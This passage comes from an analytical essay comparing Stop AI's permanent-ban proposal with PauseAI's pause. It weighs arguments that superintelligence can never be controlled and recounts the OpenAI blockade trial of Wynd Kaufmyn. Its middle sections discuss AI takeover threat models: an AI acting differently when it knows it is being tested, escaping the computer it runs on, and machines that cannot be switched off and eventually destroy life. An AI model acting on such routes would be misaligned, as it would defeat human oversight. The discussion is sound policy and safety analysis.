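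But the rule would also stop the agency from learning that it was wrong. If a researcher solved the control problem, an official who found the evidence convincing would no longer qualify for the job. The posts would also be hard to fill, because few people have expert knowledge of AI, make no money from it and think control is impossible. A permanent ban also doesn't need officials who hold a particular belief, since Congress could write the prohibition into law and inspectors could enforce it whether or not they agreed with the reasons for it, as customs officers do with banned goods.

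### Bans on AI content and votes on AI tools

Stop AI would ban all AI-generated images, video, audio and text and destroy any that already exist. Its reasons include fake pornography of children and of people who did not consent, scams, forged messages from politicians, and companies' use of artists' and writers' work without permission. A narrower law could forbid most of these directly. The total ban would also cover automatic translation, subtitles and synthetic voices for people who cannot speak.

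Stop AI points out that readers cannot tell whether its proposal is AI-generated. This supports its complaint about deception, but it would also make the ban hard to enforce, because officials cannot destroy all AI-generated text if they cannot recognise it.

To protect their jobs, workers could also vote against using an AI tool for a particular purpose in their profession, and governments would ban that use if a majority of the profession voted against it. Ideally, every profession would form a union to hold such votes. Radiologists, for example, could vote to keep out a program that reads scans, but their patients, who might benefit from it, would have no vote. Governments would also ban AI in mass surveillance and censorship, and in any field where biased training data made it do more harm than good. The group gives the example of an insurer's system that wrongly refuses a claim because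 of someone's race or age.

These measures would matter most before the rest of the plan took effect. Once governments had destroyed every general-purpose model and capped all neural networks at 10^12 FLOP, a profession would have few tools left to vote on.

Stop AI cites 2023 polls by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, as evidence of public support. In those polls, 82% of Americans did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves, 72% wanted development to slow down, and 63% said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Stop AI concludes that most of the public already wants AI development to stop, but these results do not measure support for stopping all development or destroying existing models. Someone who wants to slow AI down or prevent superintelligence could equally support PauseAI.

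### The plan for China and Russia

Stop AI plans to win in the United States first, arguing that all the companies leading the race are American. It aims to get 3.5% of the population into peaceful protest there, and then to turn to China and Russia. If either government refused to listen to its people, the group would do everything in its power to help them resist peacefully. "We should be prepared to die in that peaceful resistance," it adds. The group was still trying to establish contacts in the two countries and asked readers for help.

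Stop AI has faith that people in China and Russia will want what it wants, because nobody wants to be killed by AGI, live under an AI dictatorship or feel useless. Even if they do, their governments may not give in. Both suppress protest far more harshly than the American government, and they would probably treat help from an American group as foreign interference. The proposal does not include a treaty, inspections in other countries or sanctions.

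The order of events is also a problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, so Stop AI would have that long to build a mass movement in China. Their proposed coalition avoids this problem because China would help lead it from the start.

Stop AI also responds to this objection with a poll, in which 67% of Americans supported restricting how powerful models can become even if American companies risked falling behind China. This suggests that voters might accept the risk of acting first, but it doesn't show what would happen if China did not follow.

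### Whether the proposal still speaks for Stop AI

A September 2025 copy of the proposal still carries the February date. The demand for a permanent ban has outlasted both founders. In a May 2025 interview with Campbell (2025) for *SF protesters warn of 'human extinction' with AI's increasing intelligence*, Kirchner called a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence the group's primary demand. Morgan, writing in February 2026 under the new leadership, gives the group's goal as a permanent and binding international ban on both.

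It is much less certain that the current leaders want the rest of the proposal. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI demanded a permanent ban on AGI and the shutdown of every project working towards it, including OpenAI, but did not mention a compute cap or the destruction of existing models. Morgan and Goldman did not mention them either when they described the group in 2026. Valerie Sizemore, one of the five co-leaders, told Goldman that Stop AI remained focused on protests at the headquarters of the leading AI companies in San Francisco, and protests do not require a detailed bill.

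A ban on AGI and superintelligence applies to systems that companies are still trying to build, whereas the 2025 proposal applies to programs people use every day. But in the July press release, the group called o3 "potentially AGI" because of its score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, although François Chollet, who designed the test, had written that he did not think o3 was AGI. Under such a loose definition, a ban on AGI could also cover existing models.

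Some of the older demands may suit the present leaders better than the founders. Wynd Kaufmyn and her colleagues now talk about surveillance and job loss, and the proposal has sections on both. Kaufmyn told Morgan she wanted people from every walk of life to stand up to billionaires and demand that they stop building harmful technologies "when we are telling them not to". Her objection that companies are acting without the public's consent would apply to a harmful AI system whether or not anyone could control it.

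The table compares the 2024 and 2025 texts of PauseAI's proposal, with the coalition veto from April 2026, and Stop AI's text as edited in February 2025.

| | PauseAI | Stop AI |
|---|---|---|
| **What is halted** | Training of the most powerful general AI systems, unless developers can guarantee their safety | All development of general-purpose AI, and later the training of almost any neural network |
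| **Existing models** | Stay in use | Governments destroy all general-purpose models and phase out other neural networks above the lower cap |
| **Threshold** | More than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP, or expected capability above GPT-4's (in 2025, above 86% on the MMLU exam) | Capability equal to GPT-4's or higher, or more than 10^25 FLOP; then 10^12 FLOP for any neural network |
| **Duration** | Until developers can build the systems safely and keep them under democratic control, which may be never | Permanent |
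| **Who decides** | An international agency approves large training runs and releases; a large enough coalition of countries can veto a superhuman AI | A US federal agency whose members must believe control is impossible; professions vote on AI tools in their own field |

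## Whether superintelligence could ever be made safe

Stop AI rests its permanent ban on a short argument in its proposal. In steps, it runs:

1. An AGI could go on acting indefinitely, and at some point it could want something that leads to human extinction.
2. No experiment can show that it will stay safe forever.
3. Nobody should build such a thing without proof that it will stay safe.
4. So nobody should ever build it.

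The group points out that humans have driven many less intelligent species to extinction. It also thinks that a cure for cancer or a fix for climate change, which supporters of AGI often promise, cannot justify building AGI without that proof.

Even the heads of the leading AI companies accept that AI could cause extinction. It is less obvious that an AGI would act indefinitely, since a company could run one for a week on a single task and then delete it. Stop AI answers that "there is no turning off a superintelligence". Even if one company could switch its AGI off, its competitors would probably leave theirs running to make money.

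### What tests and proofs can show

Stop AI is right that no experiment can show an AGI will stay safe forever, because every experiment ends. But engineers never have that kind of evidence, and they usually settle for estimating how often something fails. If 3,000 machines each run for a year without a disaster, a statistician can be about 95% confident that the risk is below 0.1% per machine per year.

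That calculation assumes that the machines fail independently and that the test closely resembles real use, and both assumptions could be wrong for AGI. All 3,000 copies of an AI would have the same goals, so if one turned on its makers, the others might do so at the same moment. The results would also mislead if the AI knew it was being tested. Remmelt Ellen, the Stop AI organiser, adds in his essay *The Control Problem* that people could find out whether an AGI was safe by building it and seeing whether those around it died, but they would not get a second try.

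Engineers also rely on theory. They know how steel behaves, so they don't need to load a bridge for a hundred years before opening it. In an October 2024 press release, Stop AI ruled this out as well, claiming that nobody could prove mathematically that an AGI was safe. Ellen defended the claim in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, arguing that an AGI would keep changing its own machinery and that no sound model could predict how all its parts would affect the world over time.

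In 2009 Australian researchers proved mathematically that seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system, does exactly what its specification requires. But the proof covers only the program, not the world it runs in. A similar proof might show that an AI always follows a certain rule without showing that the rule keeps people alive. So Ellen has a good objection to any proof of total safety. His objection is weaker against a narrower proof, such as one that an AI cannot get out of the computer it runs on. Such a proof might still reduce the risk a great deal.

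### How long "forever" is

If an AGI carried a constant 0.1% risk of causing extinction each year, humanity's chance of surviving the next 1,000 years would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. After about 4,600 years, the chance of extinction would pass 99%. A smaller constant risk would have the same effect over a longer period.

The result is very different if the risk falls. Suppose it is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that:

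0.99 × 0.995 × 0.9975 × … ≈ 0.98

The yearly risks would then never add up to more than 2%, so humanity would have a 98% chance of surviving forever, even though the first year was ten times as dangerous as in the other case.

If the risk fell more slowly, from 1% in the first year to half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the yearly risks would add up without limit and extinction would eventually be certain. But humanity would have a 93% chance of surviving the first 1,000 years, and its chance of having survived would take about 10^43 years to fall to 37%, far longer than the universe's current age of about 1.4×10^10 years.

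To conclude that AI would eventually be fatal because it would have to stay safe forever, Stop AI needs a reason to think the risk would not fall, and its proposal doesn't give one. One possible reason is that companies could keep introducing new risks. If they released a new kind of AGI every year and each carried a 1% risk in its first year, the total yearly risk would never drop below 1%. But people would also learn from small failures, and might have very capable AI to help them. *Designing for Perpetual Control* points out that the longer people want to be safe, the closer they come to asking for perpetual control. However, asteroids and supervolcanoes also pose a small risk every year, so giving up AGI would not guarantee that humanity lives forever.

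### Whether the demand for proof would rule out other technologies

If Stop AI applied its demand for proof to every technology, people would have no airliners or vaccines, because no experiment can rule out every delayed side effect.

Its defenders can reply that a plane crash kills hundreds of people at most, and that engineers learn from the wreckage. Ellen instead replies that the Wright brothers could test how likely a plane was to crash, but could not have predicted everything planes would do to the world, such as dropping nuclear bombs. However, people still build every new generation of planes and can choose which designs to continue, while an AGI might build its own successors.

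People have feared before that an experiment could kill everyone. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated that the explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. Before CERN, the European physics laboratory, started its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, its safety reviewers noted that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Even without proof that would hold forever, the physicists had a well-tested theory and, in CERN's case, a natural experiment, neither of which exists for AGI.

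So a reasonable standard could forbid anyone to build something that could kill everyone unless there are very strong reasons to think the chance is tiny. That standard could have allowed the collider while still forbidding AGI today. Ellen comes close to this standard when he says that, without a sound way to model AGI's safety, people should at least have a guarantee that the long-term risk is below "some reasonably tiny % threshold".

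But someone might meet a threshold one day. If Stop AI adopted Ellen's, its ban would have a condition for being lifted, which would make it a pause. Stop AI could still call the ban permanent only by showing that no AGI could ever fall below the threshold.

### Substrate needs convergence

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, claims to have shown that, and Ellen has spent years trying to explain his argument to AI safety researchers. They call the argument substrate needs convergence. A substrate is the material something is made of, which is mostly silicon and metal for machines and living cells for people. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of one of Landry's dialogues, calls it "strictly impossible" to keep an AGI aligned from outside in the long term.

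Landry and Ellen use "AGI" in an unusual sense, to mean machinery that learns and no longer needs people to run it, maintain it or make its parts. It would therefore have to include mines, power stations and chip factories. A program that outperformed every human scientist but still depended on human electricians would not count.

Will Petillo, the PauseAI volunteer, broke the argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, which Ellen helped him edit. In simpler words, they are:

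1. No system can fully sense, predict and control the world around it.
2. Machinery that repairs, upgrades or copies itself will therefore have effects that it did not foresee.
3. Some of its parts will start to act in ways that help them grow and spread more than the system intended.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over the ones that serve the system's original goals.
5. Stopping this would take more control than any system can have.
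6. Over time, parts that serve their own needs replace the rest.
7. Machines and living things need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Machines that sustain themselves have a competitive advantage over living things.
9. So the machines eventually destroy all biological life, whatever goals their makers gave them.

Stop AI's short argument is about what an AGI might want, but Landry's argument would apply even to an AGI with perfectly good goals, because natural selection would work on its parts. Petillo compares these parts to cancer cells. The immune system destroys most cells that start to multiply out of control, but one that escapes can kill the whole body. Petillo leaves open whether a superintelligence would be better or worse at stopping such parts than an immune system is at stopping cancer.

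Petillo also suggests that humans have not yet destroyed the natural world, despite all the damage they have done, because they depend on it and because local collapses have taught them to be careful. Machines could do without breathable air and drinking water. They would also have reasons to change the planet, since making computer chips already takes temperatures and chemicals that would kill a person.

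### Whether enough control is possible

Ellen and several readers of Petillo's post agree that the argument depends mainly on the claim that no system could have enough control to stop the process. Petillo does not try to prove this claim, but gives an intuition about when prediction works. Someone can predict the pressure of a gas in a sealed container without tracking individual molecules, because their random movements average out. But with three bodies orbiting one another, a tiny error in measuring their positions grows exponentially until the forecast is useless. If the world is more like the three bodies, even a superintelligence could not foresee the effects of its own actions.

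Control does not always need a long forecast, though. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting the weather because it keeps measuring the temperature and correcting it. A superintelligence could likewise keep inspecting its parts and fix any that had strayed before the errors grew. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, raised a similar objection with Ellen in the comments on *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*. He wrote that things go wrong in automated chip factories, but the failures do not build up until everyone in the factory is dead, because people and machines notice and correct errors.

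Ellen replied that chip factories are fairly safe for people because they depend on people. If too many workers died, others would refuse to work there, and an advanced factory also depends on a large part of the world economy for supplies. A machine population that didn't depend on people would lose that restraint, so only its control mechanisms would keep people safe. This is a good reason to expect such machines to be more dangerous than a factory, but it doesn't show that their control mechanisms must fail.

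Kwa also compared Landry's argument to one by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the 2023 statement on extinction. Like Landry, Hendrycks expects natural selection to favour badly behaved AIs, but he thinks people could counter this by designing AIs' motivations carefully, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. If well-behaved AIs spread faster than badly behaved ones, natural selection would work in humanity's favour.

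Another difficulty is that natural selection needs changes that pass from one generation to the next, and computers are extremely good at preventing them. A computer can copy a file and check that every bit matches, which cells cannot do with DNA. An AI could protect its goals this way. Petillo anticipates this objection and argues that copying errors are only one source of change, because an AI would also learn new code from its surroundings, add new hardware and connect its parts in new ways. A superintelligence could avoid some of those changes, but one that never learned anything would not be very useful.

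One reader of Petillo's post thought that the argument might be correct only over infinite time, and that for the predicted outcome to come sooner, the superintelligence would have to be too incompetent to notice parts that were ruining its plans. Petillo answered that the argument doesn't assume infinite time, and that more monitoring would not help if the task was impossible. But he gives no rate, so it is hard to tell whether the process would take a century or a billion years, which matters for deciding whether to build AGI.

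A reader of *The Control Problem* asked why the machines would have to ruin the Earth when they could use the rest of the solar system. Ellen said that a population of machines would not make decisions as a group, any more than an invasive species in Australia could decide to move to another island. Some would leave and others would stay. The reader then asked why there were still cows in India, where the Hindu majority has long chosen not to eat them. Ellen said that examples from human society are not evidence about self-sufficient machines. That may be true, but he was claiming that the machines must destroy life, and the cows are at least one case of a stronger species leaving something valuable alone for many generations.

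The same reader thought Ellen had at best shown the problem to be unsolvable in practice. An AI might be so robust that nobody should expect its alignment to fail "even on geological timescales", in which case the yearly risk would be too small to matter. Ellen replied that a problem unsolvable in practice would be reason enough to restrict AI development now. He is right, but practical obstacles sometimes go away, so they would not justify a permanent ban.

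Another objection, from a reader of *The Control Problem* on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that aligning an AI is different from containing it. The reader agreed that people would probably struggle to contain an AI as it became more intelligent, but argued that an aligned AI would be helping them, so its intelligence would be an advantage. Landry would answer that the AI could not keep its own parts aligned either.

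When a reader asked for a link to the proof that enough control is impossible, Ellen did not provide one. He said the reasoning was unfamiliar, and that people needed to spend at least a fifth as much time trying to understand it as he spent explaining it. According to Kwa, understanding Landry's work to Landry's satisfaction also requires reading his 517-page book on metaphysics. Ellen said in 2024 that Landry was working on a mathematical version with Anders Sandberg, a well-known existential risk researcher. Kwa expected their result to be sound but only slightly relevant to AI, because it would assume too much.

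Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible, and says calling it likely or proven would take much more evidence. No one can claim much more than that until Landry or someone else publishes a proof that other researchers can check.

### Yampolskiy's case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, also argues that nobody could control a superintelligence. Computer scientists normally check whether a problem is solvable before spending a lot of money on it, and Yampolskiy has found no proof, or even a rigorous argument, that the control problem is solvable.

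Ellen agrees, and compares researchers working on the problem to the inventors who tried for centuries to build a perpetual motion machine. He suggested that one large funder, which had bet tens of millions of dollars on the problem being solvable, should spend a few million on finding out whether it was unsolvable. That seems a good idea whoever is right. But Yampolskiy's point only shows that we don't know whether the problem can be solved, and Ellen admits that flying machines also once seemed impossible.

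Yampolskiy has also collected dozens of results from different fields about things that no system can do. One of them, Rice's theorem, comes up often in these debates. It shows that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a certain way, so nobody can write a universal safety checker. But engineers can choose to build only the kind of program they know how to check, as the makers of seL4 did. Today's large neural networks are not of that kind, so Rice's theorem is a better argument against current methods than against all methods. Kwa similarly thinks that the average result on Yampolskiy's list relies on premises too strong to settle the question.

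Yampolskiy's other argument, in *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, is a dilemma. If people control an AGI, a malicious person could use it to do terrible things. If the AGI makes its own decisions, people are at its mercy. Since both are unsafe, he concludes that the control problem has no desirable solution.

This makes the control problem much bigger, because it includes what an AI's makers might intend as well as whether the AI does what they intend. PauseAI's condition of democratic control addresses the same worry. There may also be a middle option, such as an AI that refuses harmful orders but lets people switch it off. Researchers don't know how to build one reliably, but Yampolskiy's dilemma doesn't show that they never will.

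### The claim that extinction is over 99% likely

In an October 2024 press release, Stop AI put the chance of AGI causing human extinction at more than 99%, although it also quoted polls in which experts gave 14 to 30%. It argued that nobody could prove that an AGI would never want something that would lead to extinction. But nobody can prove that a new bridge will never collapse either, and it would be strange to conclude from this that its collapse is 99% likely. Ellen admitted that this was "a reasoning leap" and said that his colleague could only cover so much in a press release.

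The colleague thought the polls understated the risk because AI researchers do not want to believe their profession will end the world. Ellen replied that they might just as easily overstate it, because researchers had been promising since 1956 that powerful AI was imminent. He thought asking people to guess a probability was a poor way to find out anything, and preferred to examine their reasons.

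Ellen himself believed the 99% figure because of substrate needs convergence. He said that failures would build up "at some unknown rate" and push the risk above 99% over a long enough period. Even a constant risk of 0.1% a year would add up to 99% in about 4,600 years. Someone could therefore agree with Ellen's figure and still think extinction this century was unlikely, though few readers of the press release would realize this.

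Joseph Miller, the head of PauseAI UK, commented that he respected what Stop AI was doing but strongly wished it would not tie itself to the 99% claim. He wrote that even its natural supporters in PauseAI would have to say that they broadly agreed with Stop AI but did not think extinction was certain.

Kwa was harsher and wrote that the AI safety community considered the core arguments Ellen endorsed to be crankery. He quoted Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who had read some of Landry's work and thought the whole scientific community would probably say the same. Ellen responded that Christiano had misunderstood one conclusion and then dismissed the entire project. He also said that he and Landry now called their argument "formal reasoning" instead of a "proof", because readers had expected a mathematical proof.

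Landry's odd style and Christiano's opinion are reasons to be wary if you don't have time to study the argument, but they don't show where it goes wrong. Kwa's chip factory example is a stronger objection because it challenges the claim that failures must build up. He also thought nobody could reach 99% confidence from an evolutionary argument, because respected scientists since Malthus have often got such arguments wrong.

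The February 2025 edition of Stop AI's proposal omits the 99% figure and argues only that nobody can prove superintelligence is safe. This is easier to defend, because even someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can agree that nobody has the right to take that risk.

### Which beliefs would change the two demands

PauseAI's demand does not depend on whether alignment is solvable. Its proposal already allows for the possibility that alignment is unsolvable, so PauseAI would not have to rewrite it if Landry published a convincing proof.

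Petillo writes that the right policy depends on how hard AI safety is. If it is easy, governments should avoid interfering with the market. If it is hard but possible, people should work intensively on solutions and perhaps slow AI down to allow more time. If it is impossible or unreasonably difficult, they should focus on stopping progress towards superintelligence. He does not say which he believes, although he became less sceptical of Landry's argument as he came to understand it.

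The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California, are more pessimistic than PauseAI but do not agree with Landry. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. But Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that he was not claiming that making superintelligence safe was impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build a safe one in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book, would accordingly prohibit superintelligence "under present conditions".

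A person can believe that AGI would almost certainly kill everyone without supporting a permanent ban. Yudkowsky, who is about as worried as anyone at Stop AI, is an example. To support a permanent ban, a person also has to believe that AGI will remain this dangerous whatever methods anyone ever invents for building it.

A change of mind about whether superintelligence could be made safe would cause more trouble for Stop AI than for PauseAI. Stop AI would lose its argument from extinction but would still want human thought to stay ahead and still have its fears about work. Members who care only about extinction would then have no reason to prefer a permanent ban to PauseAI's temporary pause, while those who want humans to stay ahead would still want a ban.

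For now, both groups want companies to stop building more powerful general AI, because neither thinks anyone can show it to be safe. Stop AI adds that stopping too early would do little harm if AGI is further away than it fears, while stopping too late could kill everyone. PauseAI makes much the same case with Russell's rule about uncertain deadlines. People who think AGI would bring enormous benefits would dispute that stopping early would do little harm, since a ten-year delay could mean ten more years of deaths from diseases that AGI might have cured.

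The two groups' beliefs would lead them to use the time differently. PauseAI wants alignment research to continue because that is how the pause could end. Someone who believes the problem is unsolvable has little reason to fund that research, and may think it makes things worse by giving companies an excuse to continue. Ellen blames the founders of the AI safety field for this, saying they promoted and financed the development of "safe AGI" and that companies they helped start then raced to build bigger models.

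## The OpenAI blockades and the trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

Stop AI's founders wanted to be arrested so that they could stand trial. Ellen explained the plan in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, shortly before a sit-in on 21 October 2024. Kirchner and Reichstadter would block the entrance gate of an OpenAI office in San Francisco. Each time police released them, they would block it again, until a judge kept them in jail to await trial. In court they would plead the necessity defence, a legal claim that excuses people for breaking the law to prevent a greater harm.

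An acquittal would not have given the group the legal freedom to go on blocking OpenAI's doors, though Ellen thought it might. It would have cleared the defendants only of what they had already done, without binding later juries, and police could have arrested them again if they resumed the blockades.

The group claimed in its press release that a few people could "very easily" stop the development of AGI by repeatedly barricading AI offices and data centres. Ellen thought a small group could only be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and draw public attention, and that stopping AI would then take many communities acting together.

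### From the first sit-ins to the padlock

The blockades had begun a month earlier. In its announcement of the trial, Stop AI listed one on the road outside OpenAI's Third Street offices on 12 September 2024 and two at the entrance on Florida Street, on 24 September and 21 October. Kirchner and Reichstadter were to stand trial for all three on 6 January 2025, though the group expected a delay of a few weeks.

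On 22 February 2025, before the trial, Stop AI protesters returned to OpenAI's office on Third Street, where Reichstadter chained the front doors shut. As he locked them, he claimed a "right of necessity" to act against an imminent threat, which was also his legal argument. Kirchner told the crowd through a bullhorn that a company should not exist if it was building something it admitted could kill everyone. Both statements appear in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* (2025).

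The protest took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed. Stop AI had said beforehand that at least six people would risk arrest, according to KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters*. Five people sat at the entrance, and police arrested three of them before cutting a chain with bolt cutters, according to *Protesters gather against OpenAI, show support for Suchir Balaji* in the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress. A police captain at the scene said the penalty for trespass was up to six months in jail or a $1,000 fine.

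One of the three was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for 40 years. She had been jailed briefly before, over nuclear weapons and foreign wars. She told KQED that she had many reasons to worry about AI, but that she learned human survival was at stake only when she went to presentations on the subject.

### The subpoena and the delays

Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn all admitted blocking the doors. They wanted a trial to publicise their cause, and Stop AI said it would be the first time a jury of ordinary people had considered whether AI could cause human extinction.

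They also wanted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to testify. In November 2025 an investigator from the San Francisco Public Defender's Office, which represents people who cannot afford a lawyer, served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre, where he was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, according to Quartz's *Sam Altman got served with a subpoena onstage at a live event*. Stop AI claimed responsibility on social media. But Quartz and Futurism's *Legal Trouble* both reported the office's statement that Altman was a potential witness and that its investigators had already tried to reach him at OpenAI's headquarters and through the company's online portal.

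Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. At a hearing on 21 November, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. She issued a warrant for Kirchner, who had not come to court and has since disappeared. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported that the hearing ended with a new trial date of 5 December.

Reichstadter did not wait for that date either. After his earlier arrest, a judge had ordered him to stay away from OpenAI's premises. On 3 December he announced on X that he would keep protesting there, and the next evening he was in the county jail, held without bond. Ellen's plan had called for this, but it came more than 13 months after the October sit-in. KQED still described him as a member of Stop AI, and he had spoken beside Kaufmyn at a press conference before the November hearing.

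The court moved the trial again, to 29 January 2026, but it began after that date. A judge had quashed Altman's subpoena in December. When Kaufmyn went to court, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, hoped to subpoena him again if the judge allowed the necessity defence, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Kaufmyn expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed the defence and less if not. She faced up to a year in jail but guessed that she would get about 30 days.

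### The verdict and the sentence

Kaufmyn stood trial alone and pleaded not guilty to charges that concerned only the 22 February blockade. The prosecution could easily prove the facts. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, witnesses described the chain, the "large Master Lock" and OpenAI's call to 911. They also said that officers had told the protesters they were on private property and could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, and that Kaufmyn had refused.

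Stuart Russell, the computer scientist whose rule about uncertain deadlines PauseAI cites, testified for the defence. He argued that companies should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before they develop more capable AI, according to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*. Because companies might one day be able to give such guarantees, his position was much closer to PauseAI's pause than to Stop AI's permanent ban. This did not hurt Kaufmyn's legal case, since she only had to show that the danger was real and that she had to act as she did.

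On 9 June 2026 the district attorney's office announced that the jury had found her guilty on all four counts, as CBS News' *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco* (2026) reported:

- **Trespass** with intent to interfere with a business.
- **Interfering with a business**, a separate offence that covers people who obstruct a business and refuse to leave.
- **Unlawful assembly**, which in California can mean as little as two people gathering to do something illegal.
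- **Refusing to disperse.** The prosecutors' statement speaks of a riot, but the same section of the penal code also covers unlawful assemblies, and their evidence described people sitting in front of a door.

The judge, Michael Begert, then dismissed the charge of interfering with a business. Mishaan said Begert did so "because of first amendment issues", according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and peaceful assembly, and California's law against obstructing a business exempts constitutionally protected activity, which is probably why Begert dismissed the charge. The First Amendment gives nobody a general right to protest on someone else's property, so the other three convictions stood. Many news reports that August still listed the dismissed charge among Kaufmyn's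 crimes.

Begert sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven because each day in jail counted as two. She also had to pay fines and fees, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. The sentence was about half what she had predicted. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order at the next court date, but did not announce an appeal against the convictions.

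Kaufmyn went to jail on 14 August, the first person to serve a sentence for protesting against AI. Several outlets called her the first person jailed for it, but Reichstadter had already been in the same jail in December. No other member of Stop AI had stood trial in San Francisco when Begert sentenced her. Reichstadter, by then out of jail, stood beside her on the steps of City Hall on the morning her trial opened. Nobody in the group had seen Kirchner since he disappeared.

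### What Kaufmyn had to prove

A defendant who pleads necessity does not deny the crime. She asks the jury to acquit her even though she committed it. In its model instruction for juries, Judicial Council of California's *CALCRIM No. 3403. Necessity* (2025), the state's courts break the defence into six parts. Applied to Kaufmyn, they are:

1. She acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
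2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. What she did was no more dangerous than what she was trying to prevent.
4. She really believed that she had to do it to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed so too.
6. She had not substantially contributed to the emergency herself.

Prosecutors normally have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, but here Kaufmyn had to show that each of the six requirements was more likely true than false. The instruction sets no minimum probability, and a 10% chance that everyone will die is a serious threat by any ordinary standard, so she did not have to prove that extinction was more likely than not.

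She could easily meet some of the items on the list. She had not helped to create advanced AI. Sitting in front of a closed office was less dangerous than human extinction, even with the small risk that the chain would trap someone inside during a fire. Few people could doubt that she sincerely believed in the danger, since she was willing to go to jail over it.

Showing an emergency was much harder for her. The Judicial Council's notes for judges describe the threatened harm as being in the "immediate future". A 1997 appeal court decision, quoted in Alexi's *What is the test for the defense of necessity?*, required a "significant and imminent evil". In November 2025 Kaufmyn told KQED that there was a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years". Lawyers would not usually call that immediate, and she had locked the doors nine months earlier. Even Ellen had doubted in 2024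 that AGI was that close.

Her side could reply that the deadline for preventing a disaster may come long before the disaster does. Reichstadter compared the situation to being pushed towards a cliff without knowing how close the edge is. If a company is about to build something that no one can switch off, people have to act before it is finished, even if the deaths come years later. This is a reasonable argument, and a jury could accept it. But Kaufmyn would still have had to persuade them that the deadline was near in February 2025, and Russell's general case for safety guarantees could not establish that.

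Ellen had planned a way around this problem. He wanted the defendants to testify about extinction and also about harms that were already happening, such as disinformation and deepfakes. Those harms are immediate, but they are much smaller than extinction, and locking one office on a Saturday does very little about them.

Kaufmyn's legal alternatives may have been an even bigger problem. The police had offered her one a few feet away, and she could also have lobbied Congress, gone to court or joined PauseAI's marches. In *People v. Miceli*, as summarised by Lexplug, a California appeal court upheld a judge's refusal to let the jury consider necessity, because the defendant had a lawful option and had not shown that going to the police would have been futile. Kaufmyn could argue that people had warned the companies for years and the companies had kept building. That shows that the legal routes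 had not worked yet, but it might not convince a jury that they never would.

These two weaknesses make each other worse. If the catastrophe was three years away, she had time to campaign legally. A catastrophe a week away would have left no time for that, but a padlock that police could cut the same afternoon would not have prevented it.

The padlock also made it hard to show that a reasonable person would have thought the blockade necessary. A jury could agree with Russell about the danger of AI and still not see how chaining an empty office would reduce it. The Judicial Council's notes mention a homeless man who was allowed to plead necessity after he broke a ban on sleeping in parks. He could not afford anywhere legal to sleep, and sleeping in the park solved that problem for the night. Stop AI's blockade could help only indirectly, by winning attention that might lead to a law. Kaufmyn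 said she was "just focused on getting the message out", which is a good reason to protest but not much evidence that the crime itself prevented anything.

According to the AI researcher David Krueger, one of Kaufmyn's supporters, the jury rejected her necessity defence. This suggests that the judge let the jury consider it, which would mean she got further than most protesters do. A California judge must instruct the jury on necessity only if the evidence would let a reasonable jury find all six parts of the defence more likely true than not. The jurors did not have to say which part they found unconvincing.

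### The Boston pipeline case

Ellen noted that climate activists had pleaded necessity "with mixed results". Their best result came in Boston on 27 March 2018, when Judge Mary Ann Driscoll found 13 people not responsible, by reason of necessity, for blocking the construction of a gas pipeline. Bill McKibben, a climate writer, said that she had acquitted them because of the climate crisis, and that this might be the first such acquittal in America.

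The West Roxbury defendants wanted a criminal jury trial and had spent a year and a half preparing for one, but prosecutors reduced the charges from misdemeanours to civil infractions, which carried at most a fine. *West Roxbury Judge rules defendants' civil disobedience actions were necessary* (2018), by the Climate Disobedience Center, which supported the defendants, compares these infractions to a parking ticket. Judge Driscoll gave each defendant two minutes to explain and then ruled in their favour.

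In ThinkProgress' *Judge rules civil disobedience a 'necessity' to prevent climate change* (2018), a lawyer on their team called losing the jury a "missed opportunity" and said the decision set no binding precedent. Even if it had, it would not have bound a California court. The ruling shows that a judge once accepted the argument when little was at stake, but it doesn't show whether 12 jurors would accept it from a defendant who could go to jail.

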